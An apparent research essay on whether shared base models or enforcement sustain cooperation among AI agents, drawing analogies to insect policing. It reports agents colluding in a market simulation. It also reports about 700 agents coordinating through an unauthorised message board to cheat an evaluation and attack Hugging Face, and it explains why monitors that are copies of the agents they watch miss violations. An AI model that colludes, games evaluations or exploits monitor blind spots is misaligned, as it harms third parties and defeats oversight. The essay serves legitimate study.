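Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairs, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 per cent. The written ban had no reliable effect. Sharing a base model made little difference. Without a ban, collusion scores were 0.24 lower on average in same-model pairs than in mixed pairs. Given the spread between runs, the true difference could be from about 0.7 lower to 0.2 higher. Any difference in that range is small compared with the average drop of 1.28 under enforcement.

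Under the enforced ban, firms faced penalties but also received a notice every round about their status and how to recover from a penalty, so some of the effect may come from repeated reminders. The firms also did not fully restrain themselves. The program acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total. In this respect, the firms were more like tree wasps that still lay eggs and lose most of them than like honeybee workers that have given up laying.

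### Can copies police each other?

The program that caught collusion used fixed numerical thresholds and no language model. Agents might police less well if they shared a base model with the agents they watched. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that models are less useful for checking each other when they are similar.

Agents built from one base model can be less effective at policing each other because they share errors. Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of violations will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but if they are copies with the same blind spots, they may together miss the full 10 per cent, so that the second checker adds nothing. The problem is worse if the offender is also a copy and broke a rule because the base model does not recognise that kind of violation.

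Favouritism is another problem. Long and Teplica cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and others in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also rated it more highly than other text, even when people would have judged the texts to be similar. Using different base models reduces these problems but may not remove them, since Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies make correlated errors.

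Honeybee workers benefit from policing each other's eggs because they are, on average, more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. To do it, they need only a cue for distinguishing worker-laid eggs from the queen's. AI agents would also need a reason to police and a way to detect violations, and sharing a base model provides neither.

### Cooperation against outsiders

Agents can also cooperate in ways that nobody wants. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents ran in separate, isolated environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

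The incident shows that a large number of agents can work together without an imposed institution that rewards them for it. It is poor evidence that they did so because they were alike. They all belonged to OpenAI, but they may not all have run on the same model. They also had a common interest, whatever their origin, because they were trying to cheat on the same evaluation and a trick that one agent found could help the others. And roughly 500 agents used the board but did not join the attack.

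More cooperation between agents is therefore not always better for people outside the group. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. Enforcement protects these outsiders only if someone designs it to. Workers in an insect colony also cooperate to raid other nests, and the policing that biologists study protects the colony but not the nests it raids.

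### A fuller test of origin and enforcement

Enforcement has better support than common origin as an explanation of cooperation among language-model agents. Experiments that imposed enforcement found large effects, and in the one study that varied both factors, enforcement mattered much more. Agents built from one base model behave more uniformly, but the behaviour they share may be cooperation or defection. Agents can cooperate because they know they are alike, though not reliably. The robot experiments show that relatedness can produce altruism without enforcement, but only under selection in which clones benefit from each other's success.

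This judgement rests mostly on simple games, and *Institutional AI* had only two firms and studied harmful cooperation. A better test would use groups of about eight agents in a task where cooperation benefits everyone. Some groups would be identical copies, some fine-tuned variants of one base model, and some built from different base models. Researchers would reward agents either for their own results or for the group's, to separate the effect of being alike from the effect of sharing a stake. Each group would also face either no enforcement, punishment by other agents, or penalties from an outside monitor. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) already includes versions of both kinds of enforcement in a simulated marketplace.

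Three kinds of group, two kinds of reward and three kinds of enforcement give 18 combinations. Each group should count as one observation, because eight copies that decide alike are not eight independent results. Some groups should be told whether their members share a base model and others should not, because Long and Teplica found that this information can have an effect by itself.

The insect studies suggest that researchers should also count attempts to free-ride, not just successes, to tell whether agents are holding back or being stopped. They should also remove enforcement halfway through the experiment, as biologists do when they take away a colony's queen. If likeness sustains cooperation, groups of identical copies should cooperate about as much as before, while mixed groups cooperate less. If enforcement sustains it, free-riding should rise in both.
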